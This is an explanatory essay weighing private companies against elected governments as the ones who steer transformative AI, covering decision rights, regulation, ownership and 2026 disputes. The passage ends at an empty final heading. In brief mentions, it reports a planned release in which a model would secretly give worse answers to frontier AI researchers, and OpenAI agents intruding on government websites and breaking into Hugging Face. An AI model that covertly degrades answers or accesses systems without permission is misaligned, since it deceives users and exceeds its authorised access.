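# Whether Private Companies or Democratic Governments Should Steer Transformative AI

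## What steering AI means and who does it now

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that would change society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A few private companies, most of them American, are trying to build it. They raise money from investors, sell access to their models and largely decide for themselves when a model is safe to release. Elected governments have begun to claim some of those decisions, through laws in some places and pressure in others, but people disagree about how far governments should go. Positions range from leaving the companies in the lead, to binding them by law, to having a publicly owned developer.

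The definition goes back to *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) by Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. The paper described transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because "comparable" leaves so much to judgment, it also gave a more detailed test. AI passes if it could do all the work of human scientists in developing a technology that drives such a transition. It also passes if it could do the tasks that accounted for most full-time jobs, or more than half of the world's wages, in 2016, for about what it costs to employ people. An AI-based technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons passes if it drives the transition itself. A system can pass without being conscious or matching people at everything. The bar is still very high,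 and a product with a billion users can fall well short of it. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, reported that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it.

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Governments use more precise definitions, which vary. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Under the European Union's AI Act, the threshold at which regulators presume that a model carries "systemic risk" is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, the director of the National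 Security Agency designates "covered frontier models" based on classified tests of their cyber capabilities rather than on their size.

### Six decision rights

Steering AI means making particular decisions about it, and a decision right is the authority to make one of them. The six main decisions are whether to train a model, how much to spend on safety, when to release the model, which uses to allow, who may hold the model weights, and who receives the profits. As of late 2026, different people hold the rights to make these decisions.

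Companies decide whether to train a model, and they need no government licence to do so in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom. The June executive order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence, and lawyers writing for Just Security pointed out that the president could not lawfully have created one without an existing statute or a new act of Congress. In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission when a model reaches the systemic-risk threshold, but does not need its approval. Governments influence the decision indirectly, since large training runs need chips, electricity and planning permission.

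Companies also decide how much to spend on safety, and the law affects that only indirectly. Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. In the EU, developers of models with systemic risk must test them and reduce the dangers they find. Neither law sets a safety budget, so a company could comply with a large safety team or a fairly small one. The law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft from June 2026 that would temporarily override some American state AI laws.

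Of the rights involved in steering AI, the right to release a model has the least clear holder. In Britain the company decides, and the AI Security Institute, a government testing body, examines some models beforehand by agreement. In the EU the company also decides, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, even though the EU has postponed the AI Act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems. In the United States the company formally decides, after a voluntary pre-release review. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that the administration had still not published the review's terms.

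Two episodes in June 2026 showed how little the formal position may matter in practice. On June 12 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from two models already in use, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company could comply only by switching both models off for every customer. Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, which the company understood to be a way around Fable's safeguards, and that the weaknesses it had seen demonstrated were minor. That is the company's view of its own product, and the government did not publish its evidence. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the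 limits on June 30. On June 26, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations that federal officials had vetted.

Companies and governments both decide which uses of AI to allow. Companies write usage policies and close the accounts of people who break them. The EU bans some uses, such as social scoring, no matter who built the model. American and British authorities rely more on older laws about fraud, discrimination and privacy. Conflict arises when the government is the customer. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models for classified government work on the condition that nobody use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and in early 2026 the Pentagon objected. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI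 Labs?* describes the dispute as one over who draws the line between safe use and strategically necessary use, and predicts that governments will become more insistent as they come to depend on the models.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them can run it, given enough computing power. A developer can keep the weights on servers it controls or publish them for anyone to download. Publishing them also gives up several of the other rights, because anyone with a copy can remove its safeguards and no one can recall the copies. In all three places the developer makes this choice. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the US review does not cover open models. The constitution might prevent the US government from banning publication. Mark and Scher (2025) concluded in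 *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably does not protect weights as such, but they also classed limits on open release as a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before publication, which US courts seldom accept.

Any profits go to investors, founders and employees with shares, and governments take part of them in tax. This may be changing. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, described reported talks about a 5 percent government stake in OpenAI, and reports that India might take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public support. Such stakes can also expose governments to losses, and Kalash warned that a public stake could become a back door to a bailout if a developer fails.

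### Ownership and control

Owning an AI company and steering it are separate powers, and a government can have either one without the other. Kalash wants any public stake to sit in a separate fund with capped or suspended votes, so that citizens would receive part of the profits but ministers would gain no say over what a model may answer. Under the June directive, the US government took two products off the market without buying a share. According to the Cairo Review, China's government steers its AI companies through registration rules, purchasing and the allocation of computing power, and has little need to seize them.

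Owning shares in an AI company may make a state worse at regulating it. The state would gain from the company's growth while also being its customer and its competition authority, and Kalash expects such a state to investigate less aggressively. So the question of who should hold the shares needs to be answered separately from who should decide on release.

The options can be roughly ordered by how much authority the state holds. At the low end, there are no special rules for AI, but general law still applies. For example, the EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective software, including AI, without proving that the maker was at fault.

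Regulation comes next on the line, and it ranges from light duties, such as publishing a safety plan, to heavy ones, such as obtaining permission before release. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that US senators were discussing in September 2026, which would require something close to such permission and also place a duty of care on AI companies.

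Soft nationalisation goes further. The companies stay private, but the state gains more control over them through contracts, reviews, security rules and equity stakes. The Cairo Review expects this to happen in stages in the United States. The government would first learn what the companies are doing through reporting and model evaluations, then require its consent for certain training runs and deployments. Later it would draw the companies into classified work and take priority in the use of chips and power. It would seriously consider outright nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of a company or its assets, only if these steps disappointed it or a crisis intervened.

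State ownership is at the far end of the range. It can mean taking over an existing developer, or it can mean public AI, in which public bodies fund, run and govern their own models and may leave private companies alone.

Britain sits near the lighter end of this line and the EU squarely within regulation. People disagree about the United States. The executive order describes a voluntary arrangement, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls it voluntary in name only. The events of June support the second description, at least for the companies with the strongest closed models. For open models, even "voluntary" may overstate the government's role, since it has not asked their developers for anything under the review. A country can sit at different points on the line for different decision rights.

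Some proposals would stop both companies and governments from building the next frontier model. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) compared a light-touch private race with a US national project and judged both unacceptably dangerous. They prefer an international halt to frontier development.

### When markets fail and when governments do

Much of the argument over where to stand on the line uses four terms from economics.

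An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who didn't make it. A man who burns his garden waste saves himself a trip to the tip, but his neighbours get the smoke. An AI company that releases a model too early may be in a similar position, because it gets the revenue while strangers bear much of the damage if someone uses the model to attack a hospital's computers.

A market failure happens when people trading freely end up with a worse result than they could have had. Causes include externalities and hidden information. For example, the seller of a used car knows whether the gearbox is failing but the buyer does not, so buyers offer low prices to be safe, and owners of good cars don't sell them. Buyers of AI services can rarely check a developer's safety testing either.

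Its counterpart, government failure, is harm caused by the incentives, ignorance or slowness of public bodies. For example, a council with no corrupt members might resurface the high street in the spring before an election but leave the old water main underneath, because voters will notice the new tarmac.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the industry it is meant to oversee. Suppose a city's taxi board takes most of its advice from people who already own taxis. It will hear many arguments against issuing new licences, and if it accepts them, passengers will wait longer for a taxi. Econlib's *Harold Demsetz* cites the Civil Aeronautics Board's limits on new airlines and the Federal Communications Commission's restraints on cable television as American rules that shut out competitors. In AI, the worry is that established developers will help write safety rules that only they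 can afford to follow.

### Demsetz's warning

A market failure does not by itself show that the government should take over. The American economist Harold Demsetz made this argument in *Information and Efficiency* (1969), a response to Kenneth Arrow. Arrow had argued in 1962 that private markets spend too little on invention, because inventors carry the risk of failure and cannot collect all the gains from success. Demsetz objected that Arrow had compared a real market with an ideal, when a country has to choose between a real market and a real government. He did not need to show that markets fund invention well to make this objection. He called Arrow's method the nirvana approach and recommended a "comparative institution approach" instead.

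The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) reprints a passage in which Demsetz listed three errors that the nirvana approach leads to. People think the grass is always greener, so they assume that an alternative must be better because the present arrangement has faults. They expect a free lunch, calling an outcome wasteful without counting what they would have to give up to avoid it. And they suppose that people could be different, so a plan works on paper because they imagine its officials or managers to be wiser and less self-interested than such people usually are.

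Defenders of free markets admire Demsetz, but his rule against the nirvana approach applies to arguments on every side. Cole (2013), in *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, pointed out that Demsetz's essay on the origins of private property, published two years before he stated the rule, is a perfect example of that approach.

For AI, the rule means judging companies with the investors and rivals they have, and governments with the habits they have, which include sending a company an order that does not explain the danger. Frontier developers have a short record, but it concerns AI itself. Most evidence about governments in this role comes from other problems, such as nuclear weapons and climate change, and it is debatable how well those lessons apply to AI.

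## The case for leaving the decisions with private companies

Almost all defenders of private control of AI accept that companies should be subject to the law, but most presume that the people who build a model should decide what happens to it unless officials can show they would decide better. They point to the companies' expertise, competition, property rights and the laws that already punish harm. Some of these arguments support company leadership in general, while others only count against particular government actions, such as taking ownership.

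### Expertise and speed

In 2018 Jade Leung, a researcher on AI governance, argued in a talk that companies should take the lead. Leung treated the safe development of AI as a collective-action problem, one that many parties could solve together but none has enough reason to solve alone. Leung thought states, which are usually expected to handle such problems, were badly placed to start on this one because their authority stops at their borders and their laws are written for technology that doesn't change. Few officials understand where the research is going, so they tend either to impose strict limits early out of fear or to do too little too late. Frontier developers employ the experts, see results as they happen and already work across many countries.

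Leung argued that even a company that cares only about profit wants to avoid clumsy regulation, and that it can do so by behaving as a sensible regulator would have wanted. Customers and employees can also punish it for offending the public, and it needs working markets and a stable society to sell into. As a precedent, Leung cited the companies that make DNA to order, which began screening customers for malicious intent on their own initiative. The US government adopted the practice as policy a couple of years later.

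Leung limited the claim to the "formative stages" of governance, and accepted that companies cannot pass laws and that outsiders are often needed to check whether companies keep their promises. When an audience member pointed out that AI labs are not democratic, Leung replied that one might trade some democracy for speed and better-designed rules, but admitted having no solution for what the public could do if a lab chose badly.

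The appeal to a stable society is the weakest part of the argument because it runs into the same collective-action problem. Every company benefits if the world avoids a catastrophe, including the ones that did nothing to prevent it, and a careful company cannot make its rivals careful. One reader of the published talk also objected that Leung had made a straw man of regulation. A regulator can set the outcome it wants and let companies work out how to reach it, or make named executives legally responsible. Such rules don't go out of date each time the technology changes.

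Industry groups make the argument about speed more bluntly. NetChoice, which opposes federal stakes in AI labs, says private firms are agile while Washington moves "at the pace of an entrenched committee". The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The government has no business in AI* adds that a state developer would have to bid against the richest companies in history for the same few engineers, and that politicians would fight over where to put the data centres. These are good reasons to doubt that a government could build frontier models well. They matter less if it only wants to inspect them, although it would still need engineers to do so.

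Companies can reverse their decisions quickly. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it planned to have the system secretly give worse answers to people doing frontier AI research. The policy analyst Dean Ball recounts in Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* that almost everyone discussing the plan on X thought it unfair, and that the company soon backed down. No legislature could have acted so fast. But the people complaining were the company's own users, and it had every reason to listen to them. A company may take longer to notice harm to strangers, or outsiders may notice it first, as when independent researchers found OpenAI's agents intruding on US government websites before the company did.

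### Since Leung's talk

Leung's expectation that governments would act too late or too harshly has held up fairly well. In June 2026 the Trump administration arguably did both when it forced two models off the market within ten days of announcing a voluntary review. Ball compared this to a country that has no drug regulator and then, within weeks, bans a promising medicine indefinitely.

The claim that companies are not limited by national borders has held up less well. Anthropic could not tell which users were American, so one government's order led it to withdraw the models from customers everywhere. Governments have also gained some of the expertise that Leung found missing. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, was created after 2018.

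Something close to company-led governance became US policy on September 29, 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact. Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) that it sets out four levels of checks on the companies, including outside evaluation and supervision by an independent board. President Trump called it "morally binding". It has no legal force, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*, though its text leaves room for later laws. David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start".

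Leung wanted a system led by companies but "publicly engaged and publicly accountable". The accord is led by companies but has little of that accountability. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that the audit reports go to a committee that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg identified as each company's own board, and not to any public authority. It also describes a separate plan by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who hope to launch a Standards Authority for Frontier AI by early 2027. Among other things, the authority would define how companies should report incidents.

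The accord is too new to judge by its results, and governments may still adopt such private rules as policy, as they did with DNA screening. But Leung's argument was about getting started, and it is harder to apply to an industry in which, according to Basu, Anthropic is seeking a valuation above $2 trillion.

### Competition among several firms

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, made the argument from competition in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that the public own half of each of the largest AI companies, and to reports that the Trump administration was discussing taking stakes of its own. Thierer treats full state ownership and partial stakes as versions of the same mistake.

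Thierer starts from the idea that markets are a way to learn what works. Nobody knows in advance which designs or business models will succeed, so many firms try different ones and most of the failures disappear. If the government co-owned the firms, officials would have to decide, with less information, which ones to support and which uses to allow, and companies would put their effort into pleasing those officials.

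Thierer cites the economist Alfred Kahn to explain how regulatory capture happens. Kahn wrote in 1971 that a commission responsible for an industry's performance gradually comes to equate the public's interest with that of the existing companies, because it relies on them to deliver the service. President Carter later brought him in to deal with the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes and fares. Kahn concluded that the board was so captured that only abolishing it would help passengers.

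Thierer also warns that state direction would weaken America's position against other countries, and that officials with a stake in an AI company could pressure it to change what its models tell people. He notes that the administration has already used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and expects similar pressure on AI companies over content.

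In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) add that it is too early to know which companies will win in the long run. They recall an old headline that declared Yahoo the winner of the search wars, and ask what would have happened if the government had invested in Yahoo as its champion.

Most of this is an argument against government ownership, and Thierer says that "broad-based taxes or generally applicable regulations" would be better ways to deal with concerns about AI. Kahn's evidence also applies to regulation, since the Civil Aeronautics Board never owned an airline. It is a reason to be wary of any agency that decides which firms may enter a market, and so of some forms of AI licensing. It is weaker evidence against a safety rule that applies to every developer.

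Competition also checks power, because when several companies offer capable models, none of them controls what people can ask or learn. The R Street Institute essay quotes Greg Lukianoff, who heads a free-speech organisation and warns that a government monopoly on advanced AI, or a government-empowered oligopoly, could distort "the production of knowledge itself".

The obvious objection is that the frontier is already an oligopoly. The economist Russ Roberts, interviewing Ball in March 2026 on a podcast published by the Hoover Institution (2026), named Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three big leaders. The same three are now planning a standards body together. One of them might also pull away from the rest. Free Systems' *The Enlightened Absolutists* describes a company so dominant that nobody can regulate, compete with or resist it, and notes that two of OpenAI's founders raised this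 fear about Elon Musk in 2017. Ball shares some of the concern, and warned Wiblin of dangerous "power imbalances" if AI companies become worth $50 trillion each.

Defenders reply that three firms are still much better than the one that a single national project would leave. Thierer points out that a few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading firms, so the current leaders may not last. And if one company refuses a customer, the customer can go to another. The Pentagon did this in early 2026, reaching an agreement in principle with OpenAI when Anthropic would not drop its conditions.

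The reply is a good argument against a state monopoly but not against competition law, which governments have to enforce and which may be the only thing that keeps three firms from becoming one. The Pentagon example also shows a drawback of rivalry between companies, which limits a company's power to refuse a use it thinks dangerous as well as its power over its customers.

Competition also does little to protect the public from a reckless company. Anthropic chose to restrict its Mythos model in spring 2026, and Just Security asked what would happen if the next developer with such a model released it broadly and rapidly, or published the weights. If five companies can each make that choice, the public's exposure depends on the least cautious of them, and adding a sixth does not help. Customers who dislike a company's prices or usage policies can leave, but bystanders have no similar way to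 avoid the risks of a dangerous model. Competition is therefore a better argument for letting companies set prices and usage policies than for letting them alone decide on the release of such a model.

### Property, contract and the fusion of powers

The Sanders bill of June 2026 would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. Fortune (2026) reported that the resulting fund would give Americans dividends, voting rights and seats on the companies' boards. Huddleston and DeHaven cite their colleague Ilya Somin's view that the transfer, even if called a tax, would probably violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property without just compensation. They are also suspicious of supposedly voluntary deals, because a company that needs federal contracts, energy approvals and lenient antitrust officials cannot bargain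 freely over its shares.

The constitutional argument applies only to taking the shares without paying for them, so it does not rule out buying them at a fair price or setting ordinary safety rules.

Ball, who had helped to draft the Trump administration's AI action plan, attacked the administration in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* in March 2026, after the Pentagon set out to punish Anthropic for refusing to lift restrictions on military use. He thought the Pentagon was entitled to cancel the contract and buy elsewhere, but he objected to its trying to damage the whole company for refusing to sell on its terms. He imagined the military asking Google for individual search records from around the world and threatening it in the same way. Google's right to refuse would then protect millions of people, not just its shareholders.

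Yet Ball wrote that private firms such as Anthropic probably should not impose policy limits on the military, and that under the usual rules of the republic, people who want those limits should pass a law. In the Hoover Institution interview, he said there was some truth in the charge that Anthropic had used private power to make public policy. On this account, freedom of contract gives a company the right to walk away from a deal but does not make it the proper body to decide how armies use AI.

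Sacks, who had by then left his post as the White House's AI "czar", answered Sanders on June 5 by warning that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" already in progress (Ma, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, 2026). He said a government that owned the leading AI systems could watch its citizens, rewrite the history they read and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He feared that it would use these powers against conservatives in particular, and said that beating China would be no victory if the US ended up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

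People of any party could share this fear of combined power, but power can be combined without the state owning anything. A private company that depends on officials' favour might do much of what Sacks describes at their request. By Sacks's own account, the fusion was under way before the government had any stake in a leading AI lab. Sacks welcomed the September accord, but a pact between a president and a group of chief executives, with no statute behind it, fits poorly with his warning. His argument seems to call for clear legal limits on both government and companies, which private ownership alone does not provide.

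### Laws that already punish harm

Defenders of the companies often say that existing laws already apply to AI. In testimony to Congress, Thierer cited a statement that data security and other existing laws apply to AI systems "just as they would in any other context". Huddleston and DeHaven want policymakers to first ask what existing law covers, then target specific wrongs such as fraud or civil rights abuses without trying to direct the technology.

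A company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent it, and it can choose the cheapest way of doing so. Officials don't have to understand how the model works. Of the arguments here, this one supports private steering in general most directly, because it leaves decisions about training, safety spending and release with the developer and makes the developer pay if those decisions cause harm. People are already using liability laws in this way. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI under California's anti-hacking statute, according to Görgen.

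The method fits Ball's view, in the interview with Wiblin, that democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive". People are unhappy about something, and then the government responds. That may be good enough for a biased hiring tool or a leaked database.

The argument for relying on liability is much less convincing for very large harms. Someone has to trace the damage to a developer, prove it in court and collect the money, and a company cannot pay out more than it is worth. Its shareholders lose no more if the damage is ten times the company's value than if it is just enough to bankrupt it. Basu reported that Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its draft prospectus, and nobody could collect damages for the worst of those.

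### Democratic control and government control

At the end of *Clawed*, Ball asks readers not to assume that government control of AI is democratic control, by which he means control of, by and for the people. He thinks there has always been a gap between the two and that it has grown. Congress rarely passes laws on matters like this, so presidents pursue their aims through whatever powers are available, and the result depends on who is in favour. Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence* argues more generally that a government acts for a temporary coalition, perhaps 50.1 percent of the population, and rarely for anything one could call the will of the people.

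Ball's distrust is partly a judgment about the present, and he said on the Hoover Institution podcast that he might have felt differently in 1923. He also said that private power worries him less than public power because companies lack "the monopoly on legitimate violence".

The distinction between governments and the people is sound, but it favours companies less than it first appears to. Executives answer to shareholders and boards, and voters cannot remove them. If officials represent the public badly, that does not mean executives represent it better. The political theorist Hélène Landemore accepts the distinction, but in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) she proposes a citizens' assembly independent of both the labs and national governments.

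Ball expects that frontier developers will need some public oversight and does not want them to govern themselves, according to TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026), a summary of an interview. He would model the oversight on banking, where regulators supervise the bank but do not approve each loan. He thinks state ownership would almost certainly lead to tyranny. If the government urgently needed computing power, he would keep the companies in private hands and have the government use the Defense Production Act, which lets it buy ahead of other customers.

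In *Leviathan Waking*, Ball asks for an act of Congress that would bind both the industry and the government. His model for binding the government is the Food and Drug Administration, which must explain in writing what is wrong with any drug it rejects, and whose decisions companies can appeal. He would divide questions about AI by type, an idea he borrows from the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, rather than create a copy of that agency. Competing private inspectors under public supervision would handle technical questions, such as how serious a particular way around a model's safeguards is. Elected politicians would decide what counts as unfair conduct and how much catastrophic risk the country will tolerate. Companies would keep their shares and most of their daily decisions, but they would lose the final say on catastrophic risk, the question that worries their critics most.

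## The case for giving elected governments the final say

Ball would reserve only some questions for elected politicians. Others would give elected governments the final say on any question about AI that those governments choose to take up, meaning that the government's view prevails when it disagrees with a company. A government with that power can still leave nearly everything to the company until they disagree.

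Defenders of this view argue that voters can remove officials but not chief executives, that no state will tolerate a private organisation whose power rivals its own, and that a choice affecting everyone needs the public's consent. People often conflate these arguments, although a president who acts without Congress may satisfy one of them but not another.

All three came up in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted contracts that allowed "any lawful use". When the company refused, Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, declared it a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it. The government had previously used that label only for foreign adversaries.

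### Voting officials out

Palmer Luckey, who founded the military contractor Anduril, made the argument from accountability in a post on X, which Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes at length. "Should our military be regulated by our elected leaders, or corporate executives?" he asked. He also raises a problem of definition. Under a ban on autonomous weapons with an exception for defence, someone has to decide what counts as autonomous and what counts as defensive. Luckey asks whether defence includes protecting an asset during an offensive action, or sending a carrier group to the coast of a country that regards it as a threat. If the ban is a term in a supplier's contract, the supplier shares in those judgments, which look a lot like military policy. Luckey wants to leave them to people whom the public can "elect and unelect".

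Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who has for years called for more government oversight of AI, answered Luckey and other critics of Anthropic in March 2026. Wiblin accepts that a supplier's moral qualms are a practical problem for a military, and thinks they could be a fair reason to end the contract and buy elsewhere, but he objects to what the Pentagon did next. He thinks Luckey's appeal to belief in democracy conflates two ideas. Wiblin agrees that elected leaders should command the armed forces, but not that a company must supply whatever they ask for or face ruin. He associates the second idea with China and North Korea.

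He also thinks the contract was less of a threat than Luckey suggests. Anthropic could not have cut the military off suddenly, and the government later accepted from OpenAI the same termination terms it had supposedly found intolerable in Anthropic's contract. A far-sighted defense secretary might even welcome such limits, because they would also restrain a less scrupulous successor.

Wiblin is right about the coercion, but Luckey's point about definitions would stand even if the Pentagon had done nothing wrong. His point matters more when the government can't easily replace the supplier. OpenAI took the work in March 2026, so Anthropic's refusal did not limit the military for long. If the armed forces needed a model that only one company had, that company's usage policy would amount to a veto over elected leaders.

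Elections are also an imprecise way to control AI policy, because voters judge a government on everything at once. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in October 2026, 21 percent of Americans put AI among the five issues they most wanted the president and Congress to work on, compared with 61 percent for inflation and the cost of living. A government could handle AI carelessly and still win re-election because voters liked its record on food prices. Even so, elections give voters more control over a government than they have over a private company, whose chief executive they cannot remove at all.

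### Thompson's argument from power

Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, agrees with Luckey but calls his own argument "much more basic and brutal". He begins with international law, which he considers fake because no one can enforce it against a strong state. In January 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, and Thompson asks what would follow if that were literally true. His argument runs roughly like this:

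1. Some capabilities are powerful enough to limit what even the United States can do. It can bomb Iran, which has no nuclear weapons, but not North Korea, which does.
2. AI is on course to become at least as powerful as nuclear weapons, as Amodei himself suggests.
3. A company that builds such AI and keeps the last word on its use is building a power base that could rival the US military.
4. The United States will not tolerate an independent power base that rejects its control, and it has the force to remove one.
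5. Anthropic must therefore leave the final decisions to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Thompson says current models are obviously not this powerful. He does not want the government to destroy Anthropic, and he thought Hegseth's order seemed to go beyond the law.

Wiblin replies that Thompson moves from predicting what powerful states will do to justifying it. Thompson invites this reading when he writes that "might still makes right". Powerful states may well crush organisations that defy them, but that does not make it right. A shopkeeper may predict that the local gang will break his windows unless he pays, but it doesn't follow that he owes the gang money.

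Adding a premise about why a single authority should control force can repair the argument. One such premise is that rival armed powers tend to fight, and that everyone else suffers when they do. Another, which Thompson offers towards the end of his essay, is that letting an unelected executive control such capabilities leads to despotism. But then the value of peace or of accountability justifies the state's control, and its superior strength only explains why resistance would probably fail.

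Wiblin also doubts that fear of a rival power explains what the Pentagon did. A government that had just concluded that AI companies were building something like private nuclear weapons would make rules for the whole industry, to keep incompetent people from building such systems and to stop the designs from leaking to China. It would propose legislation and try to keep AI researchers on its side. Instead, the administration punished one company over a contract, though that company had done the most to warn it, and gave a competitor looser terms.

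This was a fair description in March, but the government has since begun to act more like the worried government Wiblin imagined. The June review was not aimed at a single company, and officials pressed OpenAI as well as Anthropic to limit access to new models. Congress has still not passed a law giving the government the final say over these models.

Thompson's two options have not fitted events very well either. By late November Anthropic was a listed company with Amodei still in charge. It had obeyed the order to cut off access to two of its models but had also sued over the supply-chain label. A company can obey some orders, contest others in court and decline a contract without surrendering to the state or rivalling it.

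### Supporting oversight without supporting every order

The investor Marc Andreessen accused Anthropic's defenders of hypocrisy, saying that everyone who had favoured government control of AI now opposed it. Wiblin answers that people care about how a government uses its control as well as whether it has any. Someone might support a law that lets a fire chief close streets for public safety, and still object when the chief closes them at random and demands bribes to reopen them.

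The example works because the law gave the chief that power for a purpose, and taking bribes falls outside that purpose. It would not support someone who objected to every closure that made them late for work. Anyone who wants the government to have the final say must accept some decisions they think are wrong, or they are keeping the final say for themselves. Wiblin acknowledges this difficulty with the example of a person who thinks cities should control zoning but whose mayor blocks all new housing, and says people may reasonably weigh the process against the result. For AI, much depends on whether the government is using a power that the law gave it.

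### Consent to choices that affect everyone

Elections let voters punish a bad decision, but the argument from consent is about who had the right to make it. David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute makes this argument in Open Forum's *Gods and demons*. He writes that a company exists to sell products and reward its investors, while a state exists to serve all of its people, which gives the state a legitimacy that a company as we now think of it cannot have. Wroe thinks the Pentagon's position, that companies build the models and the government decides how to use them, is defensible for now, but he expects governments will have to be more than customers and occasional regulators as AI spreads through security and civil life.

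Many people affected by transformative AI will not be customers of the companies that build it, so the usual defense of a company's authority, that its customers chose to buy, does not cover them. A bookkeeper who has never opened a chatbot could still lose her job to one. She cannot give or withhold her consent in the market, so a public body has to act on her behalf. Wroe notes that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has accepted that governments, academia and society as a whole have a right to a say in how people use AI.

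One difficulty for the consent argument is that most technologies spread without the public's permission, and legislatures deal with the problems later. Nobody held a vote on the smartphone, for example, and few people think there should have been one. The argument therefore has to explain why AI is different, and the best candidate explanation is that some decisions about AI are hard to reverse. A country can introduce seat belts decades after the car, but no one can recall model weights after thousands of people have copied them. This makes the argument much stronger for publishing the weights of a dangerous model than for setting the price of a subscription.

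Public consent doesn't require everyone to agree. The losing side in a vote has to live with the result, but in return it gets a fair procedure, with a public debate and a rule that applies to everyone. A private order from an official gives people who disagree much less of this.

### What company leaders say about their authority

The people who run frontier developers mostly concede that they lack a public mandate. Asked in a CBS interview in November 2025 who had elected him and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Amodei said no one had. By June 2026 he was arguing for mandatory testing and audits of frontier models, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had each published a detailed case for regulating frontier AI soon. In September,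 Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that AI executives and researchers increasingly say they cannot safely slow the race on their own.

Altman has spoken most directly about governments and companies, calling during the Pentagon dispute for a debate on whether "a democratically elected government or unelected private companies" should have more power over advanced AI. He added that he had long thought it might be better for a government to build artificial general intelligence. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says ‘Government Should Be More Powerful Than Corporations.’ Which Government?* reports that he told an investors' conference days later that "we have to trust in the democratic process". He thought it would be bad for society if companies stopped working for the government because they disliked whoever was in charge.

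OpenAI had just signed a defence contract, so it gave up little by deferring to the government. Gizmodo suspected that Altman would defer less to a president he had not courted. By August he was worried that a handful of companies or people would control AI. In SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), he says that people should "deeply control the future". He also warned against trading "a lot of liberty for safety", which SiliconANGLE read as disagreement with Amodei's calls for regulation. Most people can agree that the public should control the future, but that principle does not specify what a regulator may do when a company disagrees.

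Amodei's position has a different problem. When he refused the Pentagon, he argued that some mass surveillance was legal only because the law had not caught up with AI. For example, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. He was therefore opposing the current government on the basis of a law that Congress has not yet passed. Until Congress acts, someone has to judge which surveillance is acceptable, and Thompson objects that Amodei wants to make that judgment himself.

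### Handing decisions to AI

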